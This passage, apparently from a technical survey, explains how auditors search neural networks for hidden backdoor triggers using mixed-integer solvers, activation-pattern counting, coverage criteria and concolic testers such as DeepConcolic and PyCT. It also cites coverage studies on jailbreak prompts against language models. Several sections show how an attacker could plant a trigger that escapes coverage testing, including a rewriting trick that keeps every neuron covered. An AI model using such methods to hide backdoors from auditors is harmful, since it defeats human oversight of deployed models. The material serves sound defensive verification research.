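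### Switches instead of cases

Mixed-integer programming works with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It replaces the "or" with a switch $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The encoding needs a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on $z$, with $l$ below zero and $u$ above it:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

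The first and third inequalities force $y=0$ when $a=0$, and the second and fourth force $y=z$ when $a=1$. The remaining inequalities only require $z \le 0$ in the first case and $z \ge 0$ in the second. Researchers call this a "big-M" encoding because simpler versions use one large constant, $M$, in place of both limits. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), it is the most widely used encoding of ReLU units in optimisation.

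The solver first relaxes the problem by letting every switch take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem, so the solver has ruled out every activation pattern in one step. Otherwise it may have to fix switches to 0 or 1 and try again, a procedure called branch and bound.

How much work this saves depends on the limits. In the spike network with $x$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the first unit has $l=-0.636$ and $u=0.364$. At $x=0.2$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 145, because it allows the first and third units to be slightly on and the network divides by 0.001. The relaxation therefore cannot rule out a trigger at 0.2. If the search is restricted to inputs from 0 to 0.5, all three upper limits are negative, so the units must be off and the solver needs no switches.

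Even with the best possible limits on $z$, the relaxation can be looser than necessary because it depends only on $z$, not on the inputs that produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of the unit ReLU($x_1+x_2-1.5$), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, the true output is 0. The big-M relaxation allows values up to 0.375, while the tightest convex relaxation allows values only up to 0.25. Stronger encodings add inequalities to close the gap between these two limits.

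*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed that good limits let the method handle large networks. It tested whether a small change to a given image could make a classifier get it wrong. The verifier first calculates rough limits for every unit, then calculates tighter ones only where they might prove that a unit is always on or always off. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 48,064 units, this left an average of 312 units undecided when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the largest network tested, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with 107,496 units, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images.

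The same experiments compared the solver with projected gradient descent, a standard gradient search for adversarial examples. The comparison is clearest for two of the digit classifiers, because for every test image the solver either found a misclassified version within the permitted range of changes or proved that none existed. With changes of up to 0.1, the solver found misclassified versions of 4.38% of the images, and the gradient search found them for 4.11%. With changes of up to 0.4 to a classifier trained for changes of that size, the figures were 48.98% and 39.22%, so the gradient search missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to miss an image when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the permitted range.

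These results cover small changes to known images, in networks trained to withstand such changes. Both conditions make a solver's work easier. Solving times also differed widely between two networks with the same layout of 4,804 units. The first, trained to minimise a provable limit on its worst-case error, had 121 undecided units and took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 undecided units and took an average of 136 seconds. An auditor has no reason to expect an attacker to supply a network of the faster kind.

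A trigger patch also changes its pixels completely, and the image around it can be anything, so the limits are much wider and fewer units are settled in advance. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated limits for all possible images rather than only those near the given one, the average time for the faster network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, excluding an hour of preparation.

### How many patterns a network really has

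The spike network has four patterns instead of eight because its units share one input. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a single layer. With $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the number of patterns that occur is at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{d}\binom{n}{s}.$$

With one input, a layer of three units has at most 1 + 3 = 4 patterns. Dividing the same number of units among more layers can produce many more patterns. With one input, a single layer of 60 units has at most 61 patterns, but three layers of 20 can have 21<sup>3</sup>, or 9,261.

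Researchers usually count linear regions, the parts of the input space in which the network computes a single linear function. The network occasionally computes the same function under neighbouring activation patterns, which then share one region, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the numbers of regions and patterns are normally almost the same.

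Hanin and Rolnick's main result is that ordinary networks have far fewer patterns than the maximum possible for deep networks. With random starting weights, a network with $n$ units and $d$ inputs has roughly $n^d/d!$ patterns on average when $n$ is much larger than $d$, however the units are arranged in layers. To get more patterns, units would have to switch on and off repeatedly across the input space, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST and counted the patterns in flat, two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The counts started near $n^2/2$, which is 1,800 for 60 units. They fell slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially. The counts also stayed close to their starting values in networks trained to memorise random data.

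This is encouraging only for networks with few inputs. A random network with the 300 units and five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would have about 20 billion patterns by this estimate, far fewer than 2<sup>300</sup>. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for a network with fewer units than that, the theorem gives no better limit than $2^n$ for a region of unit volume. The theorem also assumes random weights, and an attacker can edit the weights so that they don't fit this assumption. A trigger would not show up as an unusual count either, because adding the spike to a larger network with one input creates at most three more patterns.

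Two regions are neighbours if they share a boundary, and crossing it switches one unit on or off, much as a concolic tester negates one clause of a path condition. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost all choices of weights in a fully connected network of any size, a region has on average at most $2d$ neighbours, where $d$ is the number of inputs. It also proves that a path between any two regions needs at most $(m+1)^\ell$ crossings, where $m$ is the width of the widest layer and $\ell$ is the number of layers. In a network with three layers of 20 units, a trigger is therefore at most 9,261 crossings away, even if the input has 784 pixels. A search still has to find the right sequence of crossings, with up to 60 choices at each step, one for each unit.

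Exact counts exist only for small networks. Serra and colleagues made the first ones by using a mixed-integer solver to find every possible setting of the switches. Their MNIST networks had 22 hidden units in two layers and ten output units. The median counting time depended heavily on how the hidden units were split between the layers, and was about 450,000 times as long for 19 units followed by 3 as for 1 followed by 21. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several later algorithms for exact counting and proves that the problem is hard in general.

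Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimated the number of linear regions instead of counting them exactly. They repeatedly added random constraints, such as requiring an even number of certain units to be on. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining activation patterns, so if some patterns usually survive $r$ constraints, the network probably has at least about $2^r$ patterns. On networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting. The estimate is of little use to an auditor looking for a trigger, because it does not list the patterns or check what the network does in each.

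Geometric path enumeration checks each path that an input can take. The method, described in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), sends a whole set of inputs through the network at once and splits the set wherever a ReLU unit is on for one part and off for the other. In the spike network, the first unit splits the interval at 0.636, the second splits only the upper piece, at 0.637, and the third splits what remains above that at 0.638. This produces the four patterns that can occur without trying the impossible ones. In tests described in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), an exact method of this kind was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs.

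## What test coverage of a network measures

A network with more than a few inputs usually has too many activation patterns to test one by one. When ordinary software has too many paths to test, testers count the lines or branches that their tests execute instead, but the program that runs a network executes the same lines for almost every input. Researchers have therefore listed things that can happen inside the network as goals for the tests, and coverage is the share of these goals that the test inputs meet. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses such goals as targets for a solver.

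### Neurons, value ranges and flips

Testers usually call a network's units neurons. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Write $T$ for the set of test inputs, $U$ for the set of neurons, $v_u(x)$ for the output of neuron $u$ on input $x$, and $t$ for a threshold, often zero:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{u\in U:\ v_u(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|U|}.$$

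If a network's three neurons output 0.8, 0 and 0.3 on the only test input, neuron coverage is 2/3 with a threshold of 0, because two outputs exceed it, and 1/3 with a threshold of 0.5. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this measure to counting the statements a program executes.

Multi-section coverage also takes account of how strongly each neuron responds. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests hit:

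$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\sum_{u\in U}(\text{sections of } u \text{ that } T \text{ hits})}{k\,|U|}.$$

For one neuron with a range of 0 to 1 and four sections, test outputs of 0.1 and 0.6 hit two sections, so coverage is 2/4. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the recorded range. Each neuron has two goals, one below its minimum and one above its maximum:

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{(\text{neurons that } T \text{ takes below their minimum})+(\text{neurons that } T \text{ takes above their maximum})}{2\,|U|}.$$

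An output of 1.3 from the same neuron meets one of its two goals. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only outputs above the maximum.

Condition-decision criteria come from software testing, where a tester may have to show that each condition in an `if` statement can change the outcome on its own. The version for networks, sign-sign coverage, looks at pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two test inputs cover the pair $(a,b)$ if $a$ switches on or off between them, every other neuron in $a$'s layer stays as it was, and $b$ switches too:

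$$\mathrm{SSC}(T)=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \text{ that } T \text{ covers}}{\text{number of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers}}.$$

Suppose the first layer computes $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the second computes $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$. The input (2, 0.5) switches all three neurons on. The input (−1, 0.5) switches off $a_1$ and $b$ but not $a_2$, which covers the pair $(a_1, b)$. The input (0.5, −1) switches off $a_2$ and $b$ but not $a_1$, which covers $(a_2, b)$, so three inputs give full coverage. However, $a_1$ also fell from 2 to 0.5 between the first and third inputs, and this alone would have switched $b$ off. The criterion allows such changes because it only requires the other neurons in the first layer to keep the same on/off state.

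Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation to measure, because 5,000 test inputs form about 12.5 million pairs to compare. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, left it out of their tests on language models for this reason. They also left out a criterion based on every on/off combination of a fixed number of neurons in a layer. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, there are 33.5 million such combinations for pairs of neurons and 2<sup>4096</sup> for all the neurons at once.

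### Full coverage without finding the trigger

The spike network from the previous section has three neurons and one input, and its output is bad only when the input is between 0.6365 and 0.6375. The input 0.9 switches on all three neurons, so a single test gives 100% neuron coverage. A second test, with the input 0.2, switches all three off. These tests produce two of the four activation patterns, but the trigger lies entirely in the other two.

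Multi-section coverage with ten sections per neuron does no better. Ten evenly spaced input values from 0.654 to 0.982 hit all 30 sections, and none of these values is in the trigger region. With about 730 sections per neuron, one section would lie wholly inside the trigger region, so full coverage would require finding the trigger. But using finer sections works only because the trigger depends on a single input. In the version with 20 inputs, a tester can hit every section of the first-layer neurons by setting off one spike at a time, without setting off all 20 together.

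In that larger network, setting every input to 0.9 switches on all 60 first-layer neurons and visits one of about 1.1 trillion patterns. The only neuron still off is the last one, which responds to nothing but the trigger. A tester might therefore hope that a neuron no test can switch on will reveal a trigger. An attacker can prevent this by computing the same output in a different way. If $s$ is the sum of the 20 spikes, then

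$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-19)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(19-s)-20.$$

Both neurons on the right are on for ordinary inputs, and the second turns off only when the trigger is present. One test now covers all 62 neurons.

Coverage figures for real networks vary widely. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour can still turn up after coverage reaches 100%. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the same 5,000 texts covered 96.6% of the neurons in Llama-2 with a threshold of 0.25 but only 37.1% with 0.75.

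### Coverage and faults in image classifiers

*DeepXplore* takes several networks trained for the same task and follows gradients towards inputs on which they disagree and which also activate new neurons. It found many such inputs, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tools of this kind may succeed because they search directly for misbehaviour, rather than because of neuron coverage. The paper also found adversarial examples throughout the small cells into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If a network handles some inputs in a cell correctly and others incorrectly, testing one of them does not show how it treats the rest.

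Later studies tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the search. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues generated tests with a coverage-driven tool called DeepHunter and retrained models on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose without a matching improvement in the models, and DeepHunter was less effective than projected gradient descent. When Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to projected gradient descent, the resulting tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural.

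Supporters of coverage responded by changing the list of goals. For instance, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) restricts the list to the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and reports that this gives a useful measure of how varied a test set is. A more varied test set is worth having, but it is not evidence that few faults remain.

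### Criteria for language models

With a language model, a tester also has to decide at which tokens to read the neurons. The multi-section and boundary criteria are hard to apply because they require each neuron's range over the training data. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) rejected these criteria as impractical because they needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal values for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data.

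Zhou and colleagues then tested whether simpler criteria could separate jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, from ordinary prompts. They used four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters and measured neuron activity at the last token of each prompt. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of those prompts or 500 jailbreaks. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16% and the jailbreaks by 15.23%. In the other layers, the jailbreaks raised it by only 2.96%.

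One criterion came closer to counting activation patterns. For each prompt, it recorded the most active neuron in each layer, then counted the distinct combinations. In the attention layers of Llama-2, 1,500 prompts produced 1,500 combinations. Adding 500 paraphrases raised the count by an average of 33.02% across the four models, and adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 32.99%. Almost every new prompt produced a new combination, whatever its content, so the criterion could not distinguish paraphrases from jailbreaks.

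The jailbreaks were the only prompts of their kind in the test set, and many used unusual templates, which may explain some of the encouraging difference in neuron coverage. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment on three models with 7 billion parameters. They started with harmful requests from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added harmless prompts, more harmful requests or successful jailbreaks. The table gives the average change in coverage for five neuron-level criteria and for six new criteria that they proposed as a replacement.

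| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +21.56% | +43.26% | +0.76% | +2.68% |
| More harmful requests | +8.75% | +7.90% | +5.82% | +11.02% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.60% | +12.89% | +7.67% | +17.89% |

In this experiment, the harmless prompts raised neuron-level coverage most. The results of both experiments make sense if these criteria respond to any prompt that differs from those already in the set, whether or not it is harmful.

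Ren and colleagues tested this more directly, with controls for novelty. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets, one with changes that did not affect the model's answers and one with changes that made them wrong. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did. For models of the Llama type, adding the harmless alterations raised boundary coverage by 0.216, and adding the harmful ones raised it by 0.221. Across all the criteria, they reported an average advantage of 0.32% for the harmful alterations. Most of the differences were statistically significant but too small for a tester to use as a sign of errors.

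Coverage was more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 misclassified texts. Keeping the variants that raised coverage and altering them further produced 1,604 with neuron coverage alone, 1,815 with boundary coverage, and 2,045 with a combination of three criteria. Ren and colleagues argue that a weak signal can build up over many rounds of selection. Zhou and colleagues saw a larger effect in a small experiment in which GPT-4 rewrote jailbreaks over five rounds. Choosing the rewrites that raised coverage most produced 32 successful prompts in the last round, compared with 12 for random choice.

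There is also good evidence that coverage measures variety. When Ren and colleagues replaced most of a test set with slightly altered copies of a few texts, coverage fell as expected in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *LeCov* that coverage rose when test questions came from more categories. Their nine criteria include the spread of attention values and the model's uncertainty about the next token, but some criteria had little room to rise. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, questions from a single category already activated 90.8% of the neurons at some point during the answers.

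The RACC criteria in the table count directions in the model's internal values instead of neurons. Wei and colleagues run 100 known harmful prompts through the model and find the 64 directions along which those values vary most. They treat these directions as safety concepts and measure how many of them, and which combinations, a test set activates. Harmless prompts add almost nothing to this coverage. But the directions depend on the harmful prompts used to find them. When the test prompts came from different categories of harm than the original 100, RACC coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched.

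### What coverage means for a hidden trigger

None of these language-model studies planted a trigger, and coverage may be less effective at finding one. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so a four-token trigger in a long prompt might barely change the result. A coverage-guided search can also stall on a sharp trigger, as a gradient search does, because ordinary text may already have activated the neurons that respond to the trigger's individual words. RACC starts from harms the tester already knows about, but the trigger may be a harmless phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

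The spike networks show that full coverage under any criterion that lists neurons one at a time guarantees nothing about a hidden trigger. The uncovered goals can still be useful, because a solver can try to construct an input for each of them.

Even with full coverage, a test suite checks a network only on the inputs it contains, because two inputs that meet the same coverage goal can produce different outputs. A proof over a region of inputs applies to every input in that region, tested or not.

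## Concolic testers for neural networks

Concolic testers for neural networks follow two main designs. DeepConcolic, which Sun and colleagues released in 2018, solves for inputs that meet new coverage goals and checks for wrong labels only at the end. PyCT solves for inputs that take a new path through the network and checks the label after every run. Researchers have since extended PyCT to small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

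### DeepConcolic

DeepConcolic starts with a single image and a list of goals, such as switching on each neuron at least once. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on the tests so far and cross off every goal that one of them meets.
2. Find the test that comes closest to meeting one of the remaining goals. For neuron coverage, the goal is then the inactive neuron with the highest value before its ReLU, after some scaling to make the layers comparable.
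3. Write a linear program for an input that switches this neuron on while every neuron in the earlier layers stays as it was in the chosen test. Of all the solutions, take the one nearest to that test.
4. Keep the new input if it is close enough to a correctly classified image. If it is not, or if the linear program has no solution, set this combination of test and goal aside and try another.

The tool stops when it has met every goal or run out of combinations. It then compares the label of each test with the label of the nearest correctly classified image and counts the test as an adversarial example if the labels differ.

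DeepConcolic holds the activation pattern of the earlier layers fixed, which makes step 3 easy for a solver. If the solver fails, the neuron might still switch on under another pattern, so DeepConcolic cannot prove that a neuron always stays off or that a network has no bad inputs.

On the three-neuron spike network, DeepConcolic's success depends on the starting input. At 0.5, all three neurons are off and the first is the closest to switching on. The nearest input that switches it on is just above 0.636. From there, the nearest input that switches on the second neuron is just above 0.637, where the output is almost 1, so DeepConcolic finds the trigger. At 0.9, all three neurons are already on, so no goals remain and the search ends immediately without finding the trigger.

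The version with 20 inputs is harder. Switching on its last neuron is still one of DeepConcolic's goals, but when the tool attempts this, it keeps the 60 first-layer neurons as they were in some existing test. The linear program then has no solution unless all 20 inputs of that test are already between 0.636 and 0.638, and the first-layer goals don't lead the tool to create such a test.

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by two or three fully connected layers. Starting from one image, DeepConcolic reached 97.89% neuron coverage on the first network and 89.59% on the second. DeepXplore, the earlier gradient-based tool, reached at most 82.5% and 89.5%. The next table shows the share of tests that were adversarial examples when each pixel could change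 by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last two criteria, the researchers started with 1,000 images and considered only some of the neurons.

| Criterion | MNIST coverage | MNIST adversarial | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 97.89% | 9.69% | 89.59% | 0.32% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 94.10% | 0.37% | 100% | 1.74% |
| Boundary coverage | 60.74% | 0.83% | 85.57% | 7.01% |

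Higher coverage did not mean more adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the criterion that reached full coverage had an adversarial share one quarter that of boundary coverage. Results also depended on the kind of change allowed. Another version of the tool lets up to 100 pixels change by any amount and replaces the linear program with a general optimisation method. With neuron coverage as the goal, its adversarial shares were 0.07% on MNIST and 13.91% on CIFAR-10, almost the reverse of the first row.

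DeepConcolic can also look for places where a network's output changes unusually fast, which might reveal a sharp trigger. It searches near a given image for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than $c$ times the distance between the inputs. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. On the slopes of the spike network the ratio is 1,000, so a pair there would stand out. For this goal, however, DeepConcolic uses a local search instead of a solver. The search compares outputs at nearby points, and away from the spike those outputs are all the same, so they can't guide it to the spike.

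### PyCT

PyCT is a concolic tester for Python programs in general. Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, extended it to neural networks. Standard libraries for neural networks process whole arrays of numbers at once, which PyCT cannot follow, so they rewrote each type of layer as plain Python loops over single numbers. An attack on an image goes like this:

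1. Choose which pixels may change. All the others stay ordinary numbers.
2. Replace each free pixel with a pair made up of its current value and a symbol. PyCT redefines Python's arithmetic so that every operation updates both parts. Doubling the pair (0.3, *x*), for example, gives (0.6, 2*x*).
3. Run the network. At each `if`, follow the branch that the current value takes, and add the path condition for the other branch to a queue.
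4. Stop if the label has changed.
5. Otherwise, take formulas from the queue until the solver finds a solution to one of them, and run the network again on that solution.

The formulas describe paths and don't require a different label. This made no difference in the program `check`, because the call to `fail()` had its own path. In a network, good and bad inputs can follow the same path. Suppose PyCT starts at 0.2 on the spike network. The solver might return 0.9 for the first new path, then 0.6362 and 0.6379 for the two paths in between. The outputs at these last two points are 0.2 and 0.1, so PyCT would have taken all four paths and emptied its queue without finding the trigger. Adding a final `if` that compares the output with 0.5 would solve the problem by giving the bad outputs their own branch. The last layer in the worked example by Yu and colleagues adds no such branch.

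They tested PyCT on four small MNIST classifiers with 100 images each. They began with one free pixel and raised the number in stages to 32 for images whose label had not changed. They picked the pixels either at random or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. When choosing the next formula, they compared taking the oldest first, which favours branches near the input, with taking the newest first, which favours branches deep in the network. The table gives the share of images whose label PyCT changed.

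| Network | Parameters | SHAP pixels, oldest first | SHAP pixels, newest first | Random pixels, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 678 | 53% | 87% | 6% |
| Larger convolutional | 2,418 | 73% | 59% | 3% |
| Simple recurrent | 2,282 | 62% | 9% | 12% |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 60% | 4% | 2% |

The last two networks are recurrent, meaning they read the image row by row and carry a memory from each row to the next. Choosing the right pixels mattered most for the convolutional networks and the LSTM, where random pixels almost never worked. The order of the queue also mattered, but neither order was best for all four networks.

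### Attention in a form the solver can use

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended PyCT to transformers in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*. They posted the paper in September 2025 and later replaced its experiments with larger ones. The original experiments also appear in *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, a draft by Hong, Yu and colleagues that describes the tool as the first concolic tester to support standard attention.

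Attention is harder for a solver than ReLU units are, because it is not linear even on a single path. To get a score for each pair of positions, it multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so the formulas can contain products of unknowns. It then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores in each row into weights that add up to 1:

$$P_{tu}=\frac{e^{S_{tu}-m_t}}{\sum_w e^{S_{tw}-m_t}}.$$

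$S_{tu}$ is the score that position $t$ gives to position $u$, and $m_t$ is the largest score in row $t$. Subtracting $m_t$ keeps the exponentials from overflowing and does not change the attention weights. A Python loop finds $m_t$ by comparing the scores one after another, and these comparisons are the main source of branches in the attention layer.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a toy transformer that has two positions. The input at the first position is the unknown $v$, which starts at 2, and the input at the second is always 1. With the weights in the example, the scores are

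$$S=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3v^2+6v+3 & 6v+6\\ 6v+6 & 12\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $v=2$, the first entry is larger in both rows, so PyCT queues two formulas. One makes the second entry of the top row larger, which requires $v$ to be between −1 and 1. The other keeps the first entry of the top row larger but makes the second entry of the bottom row larger, which requires $v$ to be −1 or less. The solver may return $v=-3$ for this formula. When PyCT runs the network on −3, the label changes from 9 to 8.

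Unlike with a ReLU unit's branches, the network computes the same function whichever of these branches it takes, since the attention weights do not depend on which score the program subtracts. A new branch only means that a different position in the row gets the most attention. That may be a useful place to look for a changed label, but listing all such branches doesn't divide the inputs into simple regions.

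#### What the concrete exponential misses

PyCT's encoding for the solver has no exponential function, so Hong and colleagues replace the argument of each exponential with its value in the current run. Concolic testers for ordinary software use the same technique.

In the toy example, the bottom row's weights at $v=2$ are about 0.986 and 0.014. The first number that the attention layer computes for the second position is a weighted average of $v+1$ and 2, so PyCT records it as

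$$0.986\,(v+1)+0.014\cdot 2=0.986\,v+1.014.$$

In the real network, the weights change with $v$. At $v=1.2$, which is on the same path, they are about 0.700 and 0.300, so the true result is 2.14, while the formula gives 2.20.

Such errors carry over to every later condition that depends on the attention layer. If the solver returns an input that does not take the intended path, PyCT only wastes a run. It always checks the label on the original network, so every change of label it reports is real. But the solver may also report that a path is impossible when some input does take it, and PyCT then discards the path. Hong and colleagues call this an under-approximation, meaning that the search covers only part of what the network can do. An empty queue therefore does not prove that no input changes a transformer's label.

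### Ranking branches by influence

A run through a transformer can produce far more formulas than the solver can handle in the time available. Hong and colleagues therefore rank the formulas by how much the neurons involved seem to affect the output. They estimate this effect with SHAP again, this time applied to neurons inside the network.

Take a layer with $d$ neurons. For any group $U$ of them, let $q(U)$ be the average output when the neurons in $U$ keep the values they have for the image under attack, and the others take the values they have for a set of background images. The influence of neuron $j$ is

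$$\Phi_j=\sum_{U\not\ni j}\frac{|U|!\,(d-|U|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[q(U\cup\{j\})-q(U)\big].$$

This is the average change in output from adding neuron $j$, over all orders of adding the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with values $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$, both are zero for the background images, and the output is $3a_1+a_1a_2$. Adding the first neuron raises the output by 6 if it comes first and by 8 if it comes second, so its influence is 7. Adding the second neuron raises the output by 0 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its influence is 1.

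Computing this exactly would mean trying every group of neurons, so PyCT estimates it once per image, before the search starts. It averages each neuron's absolute influence over all output classes, then gives each branch the average influence of the neurons linked to it. In networks where some connections skip layers, PyCT uses a simpler estimate for the inner layers, which is the derivative of the top class's score with respect to the neuron, multiplied by how far the neuron's value is from its average. The search therefore uses derivatives, but only to decide which formula to solve first.

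The most influential branches are often deep in the network and have long path conditions, which are slow to build and solve. The revised version of the tool therefore gives a branch $b$ with influence $I_b$ and $L_b$ earlier conditions on its path the priority

$$(1-\alpha)\log_{10}(I_b+10^{-12})-\alpha\log_{10}(L_b+1).$$

At $\alpha=0$ only influence counts, and at $\alpha=1$ only path length counts. Changing $\alpha$ reorders the formulas without changing their content.

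### Results on small images

The first experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. Hong and colleagues attacked two transformers, one with a single attention layer and 8,747 parameters and one with two attention layers and 103,795 parameters. They allowed one hour per image. The last two columns of the table are averages over the successful attacks.

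| Attention layers | Free pixels | Order of formulas | Labels changed | Formulas sent to solver | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | By influence | 67 of 100 | 164 | 1,031 |
| 1 | 1 | Plain queue | 65 of 100 | 321 | 1,272 |
| 1 | 2 | By influence | 6 of 31 | 90 | 1,532 |
| 1 | 2 | Plain queue | 1 of 33 | 1 | 536 |
| 2 | 1 | By influence, early layers first | 8 of 29 | 19 | 472 |
| 2 | 1 | By influence, 30-second limit | 7 of 29 | 13 | 628 |
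| 2 | 1 | Plain queue | 11 of 29 | 303 | 561 |

With one layer and one free pixel, ranking halved the solver's work, but the difference between 67 and 65 is too small to show that ranking finds more. The two-pixel rows favor ranking more strongly, but they cover few images, and a different number for each method. These were probably the images on which the one-pixel attacks had failed, 33 for the ranked queue and 35 for the plain one, since Yu and colleagues also added pixels only after a failure. That would also explain why two pixels appear to work much less well than one.

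On the two-layer network, the plain queue changed the most labels within the hour. Formulas from the last layers often took up more than a gigabyte, because each one contains every earlier condition on the path, and PyCT could stall on them. Hong and colleagues tried two remedies: solving the small formulas from early layers first, and giving up on any formula that took more than 30 seconds to build. Both needed far fewer solver calls per success than the plain queue but changed fewer labels. The researchers suggest that the plain queue solves many small formulas, and some of the resulting inputs happen to change the label.

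#### The larger experiments

The revised paper uses colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger networks. Only one of the 3,072 pixel colour values in each image can be changed, and the time limit is 15 minutes. Hong and colleagues compare PyCT with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them and retains the best, using only the network's outputs. They run both methods on the same 100 images for each network.

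| Network | Parameters | Labels changed by evolution | Labels changed by PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

In total, PyCT changed 300 of 500 labels and the evolutionary search changed 75. Only PyCT succeeded in 236 cases and only the evolutionary search in 11, so chance cannot explain the gap. However, the evolutionary search levelled off before time ran out, and Hong and colleagues think it may have reached its query limit or become stuck. A version that kept restarting might have done better.

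It is unclear how much the solver adds when only one number can change, because an auditor could run the network on a thousand evenly spaced values and look at the labels. On the two-layer transformer, Hong and colleagues tried random values for the pixel that SHAP had selected and changed the label in only 1–5% of 100 tests. This is strong evidence for the solver if each test tried many values, but weak evidence if each tried only one. A solver should help most when many inputs can change at once and trying every combination is impossible, but the formulas also grow fastest in that case.

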